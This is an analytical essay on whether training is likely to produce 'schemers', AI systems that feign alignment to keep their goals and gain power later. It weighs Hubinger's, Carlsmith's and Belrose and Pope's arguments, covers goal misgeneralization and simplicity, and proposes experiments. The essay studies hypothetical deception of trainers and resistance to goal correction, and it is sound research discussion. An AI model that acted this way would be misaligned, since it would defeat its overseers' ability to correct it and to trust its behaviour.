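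When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the trained agent could find coins anywhere. Similarly, a few unequal pairs were enough to determine which number the earlier two-weight model copied.

Among language models, the nearest case is emergent misalignment, since bad financial advice also fits both a narrow rule and a general one.

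### From a misplaced goal to a feigned one

Moving the coin exposes the CoinRun agent's error, and training on the moved coins corrects it. The counting argument concerns systems for which this remedy would fail, because they understand their own training. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes training varied enough to remove every error of the CoinRun kind. Three types of system would still perform perfectly, and he compares them to three people who follow the Bible:

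- Christ follows it because he has the same values as God.
- Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says.
- Blaise Pascal wants something else, but follows it to stay out of hell.

There is essentially one way to share God's exact values and there are several ways to point to the Bible, but there are a huge number of possible Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. For a trained system, the equivalent of avoiding hell is getting through training with its goal intact.

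Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word *schemer* for a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He sets out the argument in steps:

1. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If the reward is for gold coins, it must want gold coins, or reward itself, or something that almost always accompanies them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, provided that playing along is a good way to pursue it.
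3. So, among the possible systems that earn high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls inferring likelihood directly from numbers the *strict* counting argument. He gives more weight to a *hazy* one, in which training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further account of why it won't. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a similar condition in its general definition of a counting argument, in which having more Xs than Ys makes an X more likely only "absent any strong reason to expect Ys".

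Carlsmith weighs this argument with many others and puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. The estimate is for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation, and trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

### What a count leaves out

Let N_s and N_o be the numbers of schemers and other systems that earn high reward, and let w_s and w_o be the average probability that training produces any particular one of each. Then

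odds of a schemer = (N_s / N_o) × (w_s / w_o)

The odds that training produces a schemer depend on how many possible schemers there are relative to non-schemers, and on how probable each schemer is relative to each non-schemer. Counting gives the first ratio, and the strict counting argument assumes that the second is 1. If schemers are a thousand times as numerous but each is a thousandth as probable, the odds are even.

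Carlsmith makes a similar point with restaurants. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and Bob is eating at one of them. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he is eating Mexican food is 1 in 11. If the two cuisines are equally likely, it is 1 in 2. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants hardly matters.

Carlsmith also argues that training could select against schemers even if their goals vastly outnumber the alternatives. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the remaining possibilities. Then 100 steps of selection could offset that ratio, and a large training run has far more steps than that. But a step changes the odds only if it removes a larger share of schemers than of other systems. If schemers imitate the rewarded behavior perfectly and scheming puts them at no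 disadvantage, the loss doesn't select against them. This reply therefore depends on scheming being a disadvantage in training.

### The same argument for memorising

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the counting argument to ordinary learning. Far more functions memorise the training examples than generalise from them, because a function that generalises must give particular outputs for new inputs, while one that only memorises can give any output. By the same logic, trained networks should fail on new data, but they usually don't.

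One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data. If training picked one of these at random, the network would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. The networks in the experiment they cite generalised. The architecture doesn't rule out functions that generalise badly, since researchers can deliberately train networks to fail on new data.

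Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that outcomes are equally probable if there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. In a paradox they cite, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 cm if all lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely. The same problem arises with goals, because "make paperclips" could count as one goal or as thousands, one for each size of paperclip.

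There is also direct evidence that training favours some goals over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference between colour and shape would be expected to choose it 50% of the time. However, the 102 trials measure how consistently a trained agent chooses, not how often training produces each preference.

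One defence of the counting argument uses the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If a system had a separate slot for its goal, and the slot's contents determined its behaviour, one could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours. The argument about scheming would then survive, while the one about memorising would fail. Belrose and Pope reply that networks are unlikely to have such a slot. On their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a "goal" is an observer's summary of them. The CoinRun agent gives this view some support, since no single goal described both its actions and its critic's estimates, but it is weak evidence about systems that make long plans.

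Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody defeats the strict argument, but I think it weakens the hazy one less. Before deep learning, it was reasonable to worry that networks would memorise their training data, and a long record of tests on new data ended that worry. A comparable record for scheming would have to come from systems whose motives researchers had checked, and good behaviour in training cannot provide such a record.

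### Counting programs instead of functions

Defenders of the counting argument reply that the count should cover programs, or settings of the weights, instead of functions. Suppose all programs are the same length and a rule for addition takes 1,000 bits. The remaining bits can take any value, so about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all programs contain the rule. Storing 992 answers at 14.3 bits each takes about 14,200 bits, so the share of programs that memorise is at most about 2⁻¹⁴²⁰⁰. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰. On this count, networks should generalise, and the parody fails.

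The new count could still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free. Suppose it takes g bits to specify the intended goal and s bits to specify whatever else scheming needs, such as a concern for the distant future. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, so

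odds of a schemer ≈ 2^(g − s)

Hubinger expects g to grow with the complexity of what developers want while s stays roughly fixed, so that schemers eventually become more likely. Carlsmith thinks g is small, because any capable system must already represent the intended goal in its knowledge of the world and only needs a pointer to that representation. If the system knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, the pointer takes about 50 bits. With g = 50, the odds are about a billion to one in favour of a schemer if s is 20, and a billion to one against if s is 80. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith measures g or s.

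Carlsmith himself draws a different conclusion from the 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves 50 parameters out of a trillion, which would hardly improve its performance. It also has to work out that it should play along. If this takes 10 of the 10,000 steps that a network can perform in sequence, it uses 0.1% of the available computation. On these rough figures, the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters.

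The two calculations disagree because they make different assumptions about how training selects solutions. If training favours whatever performs best, using 50 fewer parameters makes a negligible difference. But if it reaches solutions in proportion to their share of parameter space, a solution that takes 50 fewer bits to specify is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. This seems to me the crux of the dispute, and counting goals cannot resolve it.

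Belrose and Pope doubt that theories about idealised programs apply to neural networks at all. They add that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reasonable point against scheming, but low sensitivity is only one of several kinds of simplicity.

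It is also unclear whether an argument that weights goals by simplicity still relies on counting. A reviewer of the essay gives the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

### How the premises fare

The claim that non-schemers need specific goals holds only if training is varied. When the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, an agent could earn full reward with the goal "get the coin", "go right" or "reach the wall". The claim also leaves out systems that have useful habits but no overall goal, and counting them would add to the number of non-schemers.

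The claim that almost any long-term goal leads to scheming assumes that playing along with training is worthwhile for a system with such a goal. Hubinger argues that once a system plays along perfectly, its goal no longer affects its performance, so training puts no pressure on the goal to change. Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, points out that training would then not hold the goal in place either, so the goal might drift. A system that foresaw this would have less to gain from playing along. Carlsmith also doubts that every long-term goal is ambitious enough to justify the effort, so the range of goals that would lead to scheming may be much narrower than the range of possible goals.

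Volume research supports counting weights instead of functions, but it isn't precise enough to decide between schemers and non-schemers.

The phrase "other things being equal" is the weakest part of the argument, because the order in which a system learns may make scheming more or less likely. A system cannot scheme before it understands its training, so until then reward pushes its goals towards the intended one. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to expect that training can easily reach some non-schemer goal. Hubinger expects knowledge of the world to develop faster than accurate goals, because improving a rough goal brings diminishing returns. Extending the rough goal into the distant future would then be a small change that immediately produces excellent performance. If the result of training depends on its path in this way, the number of possible end points is weak evidence of which one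 training will reach.

### Measurements that would move the estimate

Researchers could test whether the number of available goals affects which one an agent learns. In a game like CoinRun, they could place k different landmarks beside the coin in every training level, train many agents, and then test them in levels where the coin is separated from the landmarks. If all the goals were equally likely, the share of agents that pursue the coin would be 1/(k + 1), which is 50% with one landmark and 10% with nine. If the share hardly changed as k grew, counting goals would be of little use for predicting what agents learn, at least for small agents. Langosco and colleagues trained one CoinRun agent in about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so training a hundred would be feasible.

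Researchers could deliberately train some systems to scheme and others not to, bring them to the same loss, and compare their local learning coefficients. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free-energy formula to compare a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one, and at equal loss the formula favours the solution with the lower coefficient. Deliberately trained schemers might differ from those that arise by themselves, and the formula assumes Bayesian inference, so the result would be evidence about how likely scheming is but would not settle the question. Researchers could also estimate how much scheming hurts performance by measuring how much performance these systems lose when computation is scarce.

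The most direct evidence would be the frequency of schemers across independent training runs. Eleven runs without a schemer would be evidence against a rate of 25%, but ruling out a rate of 0.1% with similar confidence would take about 3,000 runs. Carlsmith's 25% is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, and one training recipe might produce schemers every time while another never does, so the runs would have to cover different recipes. They would also need a test that detects schemers from their internal workings, since schemers and non-schemers would behave identically in training.
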